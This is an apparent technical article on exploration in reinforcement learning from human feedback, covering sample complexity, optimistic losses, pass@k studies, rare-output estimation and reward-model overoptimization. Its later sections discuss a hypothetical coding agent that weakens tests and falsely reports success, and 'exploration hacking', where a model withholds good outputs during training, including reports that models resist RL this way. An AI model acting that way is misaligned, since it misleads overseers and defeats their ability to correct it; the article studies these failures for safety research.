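The advantage in scores is clear only when the penalty is weak, and even then nobody could generate that many texts. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on the other quantities can be improved, so these totals may greatly overstate what a better algorithm would need.

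The trained policy also takes a lot of computation to use, because SpannerSampling never turns it into an ordinary language model. Each answer takes about $C$ draws from the reference model, so if $C$ is 1,000, a chatbot would write roughly a thousand answers for each one it sends.

### Why a better loss function is not enough

Developers would prefer to change the training objective and sample normally. XPO, which Xie and others introduced in 2024, does this by adding one term to the DPO loss. It follows from an optimistic rule for choosing a reward function:

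$$\max_r\Big\{\text{fit}(r)+\alpha\Big(\max_\pi J_\beta(\pi;r)-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,r(y)\Big)\Big\}$$

The first term is the log-likelihood of the preferences seen so far. The second favours reward functions under which some policy would do much better than the reference model, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of this optimism.

Every reward function satisfies $r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z$, where $\pi_r$ is its regularized optimum, and the highest value of $J_\beta$ is $\beta\ln Z$. The bracket therefore simplifies to

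$$-\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\ln\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

A trainer can maximize this without a separate reward model by lowering the probability of texts drawn from the reference model. Doing so moves probability toward other texts, while the first term keeps the policy consistent with the preferences already collected. When the feedback is numerical, XPO needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ scores, however poor the coverage.

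The new term makes the loss non-convex, even for the simple policies $\pi_\theta$. Call an algorithm *proper* if it samples every text it sends for scoring from some $\pi_\theta$. Foster and colleagues prove that no proper algorithm can keep both its number of scores and its running time polynomial, even if the running time may grow with $e^{1/\beta}$. Their proof relies on the randomized exponential time hypothesis, a widely used but unproven assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time. Any method that picks its policy by minimizing a loss over this class is proper, so if the hypothesis holds, choosing a different loss does not remove the difficulty.

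The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the embedding. Each text stands for a clause, and the hidden reward weights stand for an assignment of true and false that satisfies as many clauses as possible. Unless $\theta$ already satisfies a large share of the clauses, $\pi_\theta$ almost always writes one blank text whose score gives no information. The learner therefore has to solve the puzzle before it can get a useful sample. SpannerSampling avoids this problem because it chooses which texts to send for scoring after sampling them, so the scored texts don't follow the distribution of any $\pi_\theta$.

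This is a worst-case result about models in which only the last layer is trained. Gradient descent on XPO's loss may still work on ordinary rewards, and a fully trainable network may be able to represent exploratory policies that these models cannot.

### Coverage one token at a time

The coverage coefficient of a complete text is the product of the ratios at each token. If the optimal policy makes each of 100 tokens twice as likely as the reference model does, the coefficient is $2^{100}\approx10^{30}$, although the largest ratio at any single token is only 2. Foster and colleagues' second algorithm, MTSS, needs a number of samples polynomial in the token-level ratio, even though the overseer scores only complete texts. It works backwards from the last token to the first and keeps a collection of informative prefixes at each position.

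This requires the optimal policy to have a simple form at every token, which linear rewards do not guarantee. The optimal next-token probability depends on an average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all possible continuations, and the logarithm of that average is generally not linear in the embedding. Foster and colleagues consider the assumption fairly minimal but describe the theorem as a proof of concept, because its other polynomial factors are much worse than SpannerSampling's.

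A step can be longer than a single token. In a mathematical proof, for example, each step could be a lemma. The algorithm must be able to return to an earlier prefix and continue differently. Software can do this with text, but an agent can't undo sending an email.

### When every comparison has the same result

Preference feedback adds another exponential factor. Suppose three answers have Bradley-Terry rewards of 0, 10 and 12. The second answer loses to the first about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the third about once in 163,000, so a learner that only compares each of them with the first learns almost nothing about which of the two is better. In a direct comparison, the third beats the second 88% of the time, so a few dozen comparisons would show that the third is better.

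The slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at a reward gap of $g$ is about $e^{-g}$, so a small error in an estimated preference probability can mean an error about $e^g$ times as large in the reward. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that this is why earlier bounds for learning from preferences grow exponentially with $R_{\max}$. Rescaling the rewards would not help, because the Bradley-Terry model fixes their unit.

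*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that some optimistic algorithms fail for this long even with only three outputs. Its first example concerns VPO, a relative of XPO that draws both answers from its current policy. Output A has reward 1, B and C have reward 0, and the bonus measures improvement over a fixed policy that mostly writes A. Until the learner tries A, its optimistic estimates put B and C far above A. It therefore writes B or C almost every time, and comparing those two gives no information about A. With probability at least 0.16, VPO loses at least half a point of reward per round for $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}/2$ rounds. For $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.02$, that is $2.6\times10^{21}$ rounds.

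Drawing the second answer from the reference model, as XPO does in their account, fixes the problem in this example but fails in another. If the reference model nearly always writes a bad answer, two better answers that differ by 2 points can both win every comparison against its answers for an exponentially long time.

Both papers solve the problem by making the opponent improve with the learner. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, runs in about $R_{\max}$ stages. The opponent stays fixed within each stage, and the bonus favours policies with a high predicted win rate against it. The policy from one stage becomes the opponent in the next. Learning to beat a weak opponent nearly every time still raises the reward by a constant amount, so the opponent eventually becomes strong enough for comparisons against it to be informative. At that point, the shortfall in reward is at most $20R_{\max}$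 times the shortfall in win rate.

SE-POPO needs on the order of $dR_{\max}^7\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons when preference probabilities are linear in $d$ features and there are $N$ candidate reward functions. This removes the exponential factor, but $R_{\max}^7$ is larger than $e^{R_{\max}}$ until $R_{\max}$ reaches about 21.5. With $R_{\max}=10$, 4,096 16-bit weights and an error of 5% of the reward range, the formula gives about $7\times10^{15}$ comparisons. Like XPO, SE-POPO chooses its policies by optimizing an objective over a class, so it probably has the same computational obstacle.

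Li and Yan compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Their regret bound grows like $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, slightly faster than $\sqrt T$ for small $\beta$, and polynomially rather than exponentially with the reward range $R_{\max}$. But they prove it only for a single repeated prompt, and the bound also grows polynomially with the number of outputs $K$, so for text it again depends on the size of a vast output space.

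Chen and colleagues tested SE-POPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds of data collection, with a reward model in place of human judges. To save time, they dropped the part of the bonus that requires fresh samples during each update.

| Method | Win rate, same kind of prompts as in training | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts with the training judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 score, adjusted for length | Average length |
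|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO (passive) | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1% | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2% | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1% | 2,358 |

When the training judge also evaluates the answers, active exploration adds about one percentage point. The gains on AlpacaEval 2.0 are larger, but a different judge measures them, so they are weaker evidence that the learner explored the training judge's preferences more efficiently. Both exploration bonuses also made answers longer, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the term that lowers the probability of comparison answers.

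A separate test of the choice of opponent fits the theory better. One version of iterative DPO took both answers from the latest policy, and the other took one answer from the original model. After two rounds, both had a win rate of about 87% against the original model. After three, the version that took both answers from the latest policy had reached 91.2%, and the other 89.4%.

### Choosing which answers to check

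Thompson sampling explores actively without a bonus. It draws a reward function at random from those that fit the data and acts as if that function were correct. Liu and colleagues used it in their 2024 alignment method. Recent experiments have mostly used novelty bonuses on tasks where a program can check the answer.

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) tests an idea close to the first stage of SpannerSampling. Its method, RepExp, represents each answer by the average of the model's hidden states, compressed to 512 numbers. RepExp generates a large pool of answers and repeatedly picks the one with the highest elliptic bonus relative to those already picked. Only the picked answers go to the checker.

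For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, this improved checking efficiency by over 50% compared with random selection on two mathematics benchmarks, a programming benchmark and the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24. The benefits were largest on hard questions and for strong models. The 0.5-billion-parameter model gained nothing or got worse, probably because its hidden states don't reliably reflect which answers differ in substance. RepExp also failed to help when the pool came from high-temperature sampling. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that the incoherent answers in such a pool look novel without being correct. A novelty bonus is useful only if something else has already excluded most incoherent answers.

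An experiment with proteins has the largest difference between the two budgets. The team generated 2,048 sequences for each of many lengths and counted a sequence as successful if software predicted a plausible folded structure. Random selection needed 240 checks on average to find a success, while RepExp needed 6.7. If each check were a laboratory test, avoiding that many could be well worth generating 2,048 candidates. For a mathematics problem with an automatic checker, generating the pool usually takes more computation than checking it, and Tuyls and colleagues say that the selection method does not save computation.

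They also tried applying the bonus as the model generated each answer, which avoids the large pool. On 200 hard mathematics questions, this method solved fewer than ordinary sampling did until the budget exceeded roughly 512 to 640 answers per question. It also required at least one extra pass through the model per token.

### Putting the bonus into training

Tuyls and colleagues trained models by adding the bonus to the reward in GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. They measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a secondary-school competition, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with RepExp did as well with 80 answers as the one trained with plain GRPO did with 256. Across the three mathematics benchmarks, RepExp needed 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer answers to match GRPO at 256.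 Plain GRPO did worse than the untrained model at large $k$, while RepExp did at least as well as the untrained model. For small $k$, RepExp's advantage was smaller or absent.

A bonus applied directly to the model can also damage it. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, argue that a mathematics checker cannot detect when exploration makes a model forget unrelated knowledge. Their method, Exploration-Distillation, therefore trains a separate *explorer* with a novelty bonus. The explorer earns the bonus only for correct answers, because rewarding all novel answers led it to write garbage. The method keeps the shortest correct answer to each problem, up to 500 per round, and trains a *student* to imitate them. The student then continues with ordinary reinforcement learning, without the bonus.

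They compared the method with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. Each run used 300 training steps with 64 answers per step. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for one answer and for 64.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B, 1 / 64 answers | Qwen3-4B, 1 / 64 answers | Ministral-3-3B, 1 / 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO with a novelty bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
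| DAPO with four times as many steps | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| Exploration-Distillation | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

Adding the bonus directly made DAPO slightly worse at mathematics and lowered its general-knowledge test scores below those of the untrained model. Exploration-Distillation beat even the run with four times as many steps. Not all of this gain comes from novelty, because the filter also matters a great deal. On the 2024 AIME, the smallest model scored 52.8% after one round of the full method, 50.1% with DAPO, and 49.8% when the student imitated unfiltered answers before its reinforcement learning. In another test, the elliptic bonus that theorists favour scored 0.9 percentage points lower than the main bonus, which measures how badly a small network predicts the output of a fixed random network.

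For all three models, the gain over DAPO was larger with 64 answers than with one. Ministral, for example, gained 12.4 points with 64 answers and 5.1 with one. When the two teams compared trained models, exploration still helped at the largest budgets they used, which were 64 and 256 answers per question. Budgets of this size mainly test whether a model can produce answers with a probability of at least a few in a thousand. A correct answer with reference probability $10^{-12}$ would almost never appear in the candidate pool, so a method that selects from the pool could almost never choose it.

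## Outputs the model rarely samples

An output with probability $p$ first appears after $1/p$ samples on average, and a trainer needs about $3/p$ samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. Until the output appears, the learner has no direct evidence that it would score well.

### Groups without a success

GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, gives answer $i$ the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean of the group's scores}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's scores}}$$

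which takes the place of $\Psi$ in the policy update. Suppose a program marks 16 answers as right or wrong. If exactly one is right, its weight is $\sqrt{15}\approx3.9$ and each wrong answer gets about $-0.26$, so the update strongly favours the rare success. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the mean, all the weights are zero, and the prompt has no direct effect on the model. The same happens if all 16 are right.

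A group contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^{16}$. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had 332,800 such groups. The last column shows how many would contain a success if $p$ were the same for every prompt.

| Probability $p$ of a right answer | Chance of a success in a group of 16 | Groups with a success, out of 332,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 271,000 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 49,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 5,300 |
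| $10^{-6}$ | 0.0016% | 5 |
| $10^{-12}$ | $1.6\times10^{-9}$% | 0.000005 |

At $p=10^{-6}$, the five successes would probably come from five different prompts. Even if the trainer kept repeating one prompt, and each success made the right answer ten times as likely, the first success would take an expected million samples, the second 100,000, the third 10,000 and so on. The first would therefore account for about nine-tenths of the expected total.

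Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, notes that the regularized optimum makes correct answers more likely however rare they are. At $\beta=0.1$, it would raise a success rate of 0.1% to 96%. But a learner that hasn't sampled a correct answer has no information about which way to update. With eight answers per prompt, 92% of groups contain no correct answer even when the success rate is 1%.

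A reward model with fine-grained scores rarely gives exact ties, so the weights are seldom all zero. But the update then reflects only small differences between the answers in the group.

### Updates from other prompts

While a good answer goes unseen, training on other prompts can change its probability. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, approximate the effect of one small update as

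$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\;\approx\; s\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y'\mid x')$$

where $y$ is the answer sampled for prompt $x$, $A$ is its weight and $s$ is the step size. If the two gradients point in similar directions, rewarding $y$ also makes $y'$ more likely. If they point in opposite directions, it makes $y'$ less likely. Whether reinforcement learning uncovers rare answers depends largely on which effect dominates.

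In their experiments on mathematics, the harmful effect grew during training. Accuracy with one attempt kept rising, but after about 300 steps pass@256 fell below that of the untrained model. This was partly because the Qwen2.5-Math models they trained can solve problems in code or in prose. Prose was more accurate on the training problems, so training gradually drove out code. Code had been the better method on the Minerva benchmark, and performance dropped on the problems that relied on it.

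*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that such a trade-off can be unavoidable when training reweights strategies that many prompts share. Suppose strategy A works only on 90% of prompts and strategy B only on the other 10%, and each succeeds half the time on the prompts where it works. A model that uses the two equally often succeeds on 25% of first attempts and solves nearly every prompt within 256 attempts. If training makes the model use strategy A 99.9% of the time, first-attempt success rises to 45%, but the share of prompts solved within 256 attempts falls to 91%.

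Penalizing a wrong answer doesn't reliably make a rare correct one more likely. Suppose a model chooses between three next tokens with probabilities of about 0.9, 0.1 and $10^{-6}$, and an update penalizes the second. In *Beyond the Sampled Token*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) explain that the most likely alternative gets the largest boost, which they call the squeeze effect. In this example, a gradient step on the three scores that determine these probabilities makes the third token even less likely.

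### Beyond the reference model

In 2025, Yang Yue and others argued that reinforcement learning mainly helps a model find solutions it could already produce. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), their evidence was that the model without reinforcement learning catches up when both models get enough attempts. ProRL, a 2025 paper on prolonged training by Mingjie Liu and others, claimed that reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model solves. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Liu and others attribute the loss of coverage to limited training and overspecialized pretraining.

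Later experiments mostly reproduce the pattern Yue's team found, but show that changes to the method can remove the loss. Each pair of numbers gives the percentage of problems solved with one attempt and with 256 attempts.

| Study | Model and problems | Untrained | Standard training | Modified method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Minerva | 11.6 / 66.9 | 29.4 / 60.7 | 30.4 / 71.7 |
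| Zhou | Qwen2.5-7B, Omni-MATH | 10.2 / 69.1 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 29.0 / 73.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2022–2025 | 10.3 / 61.6 | 19.8 / 61.4 | 19.0 / 67.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2022–2025 | 19.8 / 68.3 | 28.3 / 66.8 | 27.2 / 72.5 |

The modification by Nguyen and colleagues trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, and penalizes the model for forgetting answers that the reference model gives. Zhou instead holds the policy close to the reference model on any prompt where all eight of the reference model's answers failed.

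Zhou's averages obscure a loss on problems that the untrained model solved less than 10% of the time but had a fair chance of solving within 256 attempts. Standard training lowered pass@256 on these problems by 39 points, and the modified method removed the loss. The results come from a workshop paper on one model family, and its tables are hard to reconcile because one lists 654 lost problems in this group alone and another lists 201 in total.

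Zhang and colleagues combined the untrained and trained models during generation. The untrained model writes each token unless the two models' top choices differ, in which case the trained model's choice replaces it. On Qwen3-4B, this replaced about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain in first-attempt accuracy from training. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 6.1 percentage points more problems than the trained model (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its advantage over the untrained model was less certain, with an interval from $-0.3$ to 10.7. Much of what training adds therefore seems compatible with keeping the untrained model's variety. Zhang and colleagues caution that these results do not show that training created solutions the untrained model could not produce.

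Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim of new solutions in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*. They replace the usual penalty $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ with the *forward* divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which penalizes the policy for dropping texts the reference model writes but hardly at all for adding new ones. They argue that under the usual penalty, the policy can never give probability to a text with reference probability zero. That is correct, but a language model normally gives every text a positive probability, so in practice the limit concerns extremely rare texts.

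They tested Qwen2.5 models on AIME problems that the untrained model had never solved. With 1,024 attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with their method solved 35% of these problems from 2024 and 48% from 2025, compared with 25% and 17% for the model trained with the usual penalty. At 3 billion parameters, the models trained with each method solved 12.5% of the 2024 problems. Models given standard training also solved some problems that had looked out of reach.

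Some of these apparent discoveries may be luck. If the untrained model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it will fail all 1,024 attempts 36% of the time, and a second batch of 1,024 from the same model would then solve the problem 64% of the time. A fair test gives the untrained model a second batch too. The number of problems is also small, since each year of AIME has only 30 and the untrained models solved more than half of them.

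### Objections to pass@k

A right answer can come from wrong reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time, and 256 guesses 23% of the time. Wen and others therefore had a language model check the reasoning as well as the answer. *BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wen and others' study found that training makes reasoning more valid, but had mixed results for larger numbers of attempts. *BODHI* also cites work by Yuan and others that disputes whether a lower pass@k means less diverse reasoning.

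Saha and colleagues measured diversity more directly. They gave models the same partial solutions to 235 AIME questions and compared how strongly each model favored one continuation over another. Models trained with reinforcement learning had stronger preferences than models trained to imitate solutions, even between different mathematical approaches, so the narrowing is not just stylistic. The models trained with reinforcement learning also backtracked better in mazes, which may partly explain why they need fewer attempts.

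Pass@k is the wrong measure of cumulative regret, because a user who receives one answer gains nothing from a correct answer that would have appeared on the 200th sample. It is more useful as a test of what further training could find. These experiments support the view that standard training makes correct answers common when the model already samples them occasionally. They provide little evidence about much rarer answers. They also used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger training runs behind frontier models.

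### Rare harm and rare honesty

Rarity has opposite effects on harmful and good outputs. If a harmful output costs $\rho$ and has probability $p$, its expected total cost over $T$ decisions is $\rho pT$. With $\rho=\$10$, $p=10^{-6}$ and 100 million decisions, it occurs about 100 times and costs about \$1,000 in total. The model loses nothing by failing to explore this output, and if it does sample it, a low score makes the output rarer still. This is why a reward class with at most one bad output is easy to learn.

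Now suppose the good output has probability $p$ and every common output is worse by $\delta$. The expected total loss is $(1-p)\,\delta\,T$. With $\delta$ at only 10 cents, this comes to \$10 million, ten thousand times the harm from the rare \$10 mistake.

The low-stakes argument is therefore weakest when the common outputs all share a subtle flaw and the honest output is rare. For example, a coding agent that can't get a program to pass a test might nearly always weaken the test and report success, admitting failure only one time in a million. The overseer would score the admission higher but almost never sees one. The false reports' scores differ, if at all, for other reasons, such as clarity, so training makes the false reports clearer. More frequent retraining doesn't help, because the new data also contain almost no admissions. With a KL penalty at $\beta=0.1$, even the regularized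 optimum would admit failure at most about 2% of the time.

The low estimate for rare harm holds only if $p$ stays small. Suppose a model makes the \$10 mistake whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, and one prompt in a million contains it. If people start using the model differently and the phrase appears in 10% of prompts, the cost over 100 million decisions rises from \$1,000 to \$100 million.

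Retraining can limit this loss if it works quickly. With a delay of 1,000 decisions, the model does only about \$1,000 of harm before the first update. But one update may not remove the behaviour, and another phrase may trigger it later. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on continued training during deployment to handle such shifts, and assumes Christiano's low-stakes setting.

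### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Before deploying a model, a developer may want to know how rare a harmful output is. If the output never appears in $n$ samples, its probability is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Ruling out a probability above $10^{-9}$ therefore takes about three billion samples. Measuring a probability $p$ with a typical relative error of 10% takes about $100/p$ samples.

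A single forward pass gives the probability of one exact text given one prompt, without any sampling. Estimating the probability of harmful output becomes hard when many different texts would be harmful or when the harm depends on rare prompts.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares estimators on small models with eight kinds of input. Some use importance sampling, which oversamples inputs likely to trigger the output and then corrects for the oversampling. Others extrapolate from the model's internal activations. The best average error scores, 2.2 on one model and 3.2 on another, came from importance sampling. Always guessing the same probability scored 6.5 and 6.9. No method was best for every kind of input. The scores can be used to rank the methods but don't translate directly into a percentage error.

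*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ by splitting a rare event into more likely steps. For example, a probability of $10^{-9}$ could be the product of nine steps that each succeed one time in ten, and a few thousand samples are enough to measure each step. Errors multiply across steps, so if all nine estimates are 10% too high, the final estimate is about 2.4 times the true value. The method also needs a score for how close a case is to the event, which may be hard to define for something like a subtle lie.

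All these methods require the developer to specify the output of interest. For a rare good answer, specifying it is often the main difficulty, because a developer who can recognise and write such an answer can train the model on it directly. Another model can sometimes supply a starting point instead. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the model continue a smaller model's partial solution in about a fifth of training cases. This can lead the model to approaches it would rarely begin on its own, even when the smaller model's start is poor.

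### Exploration guarantees

A model could also keep good outputs rare on purpose, avoiding them during training so that they are not reinforced. This is called *exploration hacking*. For example, a model might be able to expose flaws in another system's arguments but never do so while an overseer is scoring it. The effect on training is the same as when the output is rare by accident, because no sampled group contains it and so no update favours it. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploration Hacking* that models deliberately trained to underperform can resist reinforcement learning, and that current frontier models sometimes reason about suppressing exploration.

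Buhl and colleagues propose a setup in which two AI systems debate an answer and a judge decides who wins. They argue that the systems will be mostly honest once neither can gain much by changing its strategy. A reward curve that has levelled off can't establish that the debaters have reached this point, because it could look the same if they were withholding their best arguments. Buhl and colleagues therefore call for an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the model isn't giving up substantial reward by leaving strategies untried. They don't know how to obtain a robust guarantee and describe this as a major gap in their argument.

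They suggest several partial tests. A developer could sample many answers from a trusted model and keep the best one, which gives a lower limit on the reward the system should be able to earn. But this finds only strategies that the trusted model uses at least about once in that many samples. The developer could also freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, this is some evidence that it was not exploration hacking, although the opponent may also fail to find arguments it rarely samples. They also propose training a model to predict the gains from further exploration, and examining the system's weights for signs that some additional data would have an unusually large effect.

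The password problem rules out such a guarantee for arbitrary rewards, so a usable guarantee has to rest on knowledge of the rewards or the model. Buhl and colleagues expect it to require new ways of examining a model's internals. They think this is more tractable than detecting scheming, because the reward a model gives up is easier to define than its intentions. They also note that the guarantee is much less useful if the reward itself may be wrong.

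## Reward models as a substitute for full information

An overseer can't score an honest answer that the model never writes, but a reward model can give any text a predicted score $\hat r(x,y)$, even one that a developer types in. The learner then seems to have full information, and Hedge's regret bound, which depends on $K$ only through $\ln K$, seems to apply. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning relied on this substitution.

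A learner with a reward model can look up the score of any text without knowing which of the $K$ texts scores highest. In the password problem, even a learner with a perfect reward model needs about $K/2$ lookups on average. These lookups use computation instead of the overseer's time, but nobody could run $10^{500}$ of them. In practice, trainers sample texts from the policy and look up only those, so an output with probability $10^{-12}$ is as hard to find as before. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures search by the number of texts the learner samples from the reference model. The learner sees the probability and predicted score of each sampled text.

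### Two errors that matter

Let $r^\star$ be the overseer's average score, $\pi^\star$ the comparator and $\hat\pi$ the learner's policy. Adding and subtracting the predicted scores splits the learner's loss into three parts:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}[r^\star]-\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[r^\star]=\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}[r^\star-\hat r]+\big(\mathbb E_{\pi^\star}[\hat r]-\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\hat r]\big)+\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r^\star]$$

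The middle part is at most zero if the search finds a policy whose average predicted score is at least the comparator's. The loss is then at most the reward model's underestimate on the comparator's outputs plus its overestimate on the learner's. Suppose the comparator's outputs have an average true reward of 0.9 and the reward model gives them 0.7, while the learner's have an average true reward of 0.4 and get 0.75. The loss is 0.5, and the bound is $0.2+0.35=0.55$. If the reward model overrated every output by the same amount, the two errors would cancel.

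Developers usually measure a reward model's error on texts from the reference model, as $\varepsilon^2=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[(\hat r-r^\star)^2]$. Optimization then shifts the policy toward other texts. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality converts the measured error into a bound for any policy $\pi$:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}|\hat r-r^\star|=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|\hat r-r^\star|\Big]\le\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2},\qquad C=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

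$C$ is an average density ratio, so it can be much smaller than the coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio. In the earlier example with four outputs, the regularized optimum has an average ratio of 2.4 and a largest ratio of 95.

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is 0.2 for $C=4$ and becomes vacuous at $C=100$. At $C=22{,}000$, which is about the highest ratio that a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$ allows, it is about 15. The comparator's error and the learner's error each have their own $C$.

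The comparator's share of this loss is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues prove that any method that relies only on the reward model loses at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ under some true rewards, where $C\ge16$ is an upper bound on the comparator's average ratio. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $C=400$, this minimum loss is half a point per answer.

The loss recurs in every round. If Hedge runs on the predicted scores, its regret by the overseer's scores is at most

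$$\sqrt{\frac{T\ln K}{2}}+T\,(u+o)$$

where $u$ is the average underestimate on the comparator's outputs and $o$ the average overestimate on the learner's. Take the running example of 100 million decisions with \$10 mistakes, and let $u+o=0.2$. The first term allows a loss of \$2.4 million and the second \$200 million. Retraining more often against the same reward model leaves the second term unchanged. Christiano's low-stakes argument assumes unbiased estimates, and a fixed reward model doesn't provide them.

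### Picking the best of N answers

*Best-of-N sampling* is the simplest way to optimize against a reward model. It draws $N$ answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest predicted score. This makes no answer more than $N$ times as likely as before, so the overestimate on its outputs is at most $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. Ignoring constants, Huang and colleagues bound its total loss, for rewards between 0 and 1, by

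$$\frac{C\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term accounts for the chance that none of the $N$ answers is as good as the comparator's. Here are the values for $C=4$ and an accurate reward model with $\varepsilon=0.01$.

| Answers sampled | Loss from missing good answers | Loss from reward-model errors | Bound on total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.921 | 0.045 | 0.966 |
| 150 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.245 |
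| 1,500 | 0.012 | 0.387 | 0.400 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 1.002 (vacuous) |

Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does rise at large $N$, growing like $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ up to logarithms. Even with the best choice of $N$, the loss can be of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, which is larger than the unavoidable $\varepsilon$ for a well-covered comparator.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the unavoidable rate by limiting how much a high predicted score can raise an answer's probability. It aims to sample from

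$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\Big\{0,\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\}$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. An answer's probability grows linearly with its score here, whereas under KL regularization it grows exponentially. In the example with four outputs at $\beta=0.1$, the rarest output becomes 5.7 times as likely instead of 95 times. With a suitable $\beta$, the loss is at most of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, or 0.02 for the numbers in the table, and it takes about 200 samples per prompt, ignoring constants and logarithms. Taking more samples does not weaken the guarantee. But choosing $\beta$ correctly requires knowing $C$ and $\varepsilon$.

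On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as $N$ increased, while InferenceTimePessimism kept its gains.

Tuning the algorithm cannot make up for poor coverage. Suppose the reference model writes a good answer with probability $p$. A comparator that writes only good answers, in the same relative proportions as the reference model, has $C=1/p$. The bound $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2/p}$ is then vacuous when $p$ is below $\varepsilon^2$. For a reward model with a typical error of 0.1, the bound therefore gives no guarantee of matching good answers that the reference model writes less than 1% of the time.

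### How far optimization goes wrong in practice

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by replacing people with a large "gold" reward model whose scores counted as the truth. They trained smaller proxies on its comparisons and optimized GPT-3 models against those proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves fit

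$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. In the first formula, the gain peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and is gone at twice that distance. The team chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

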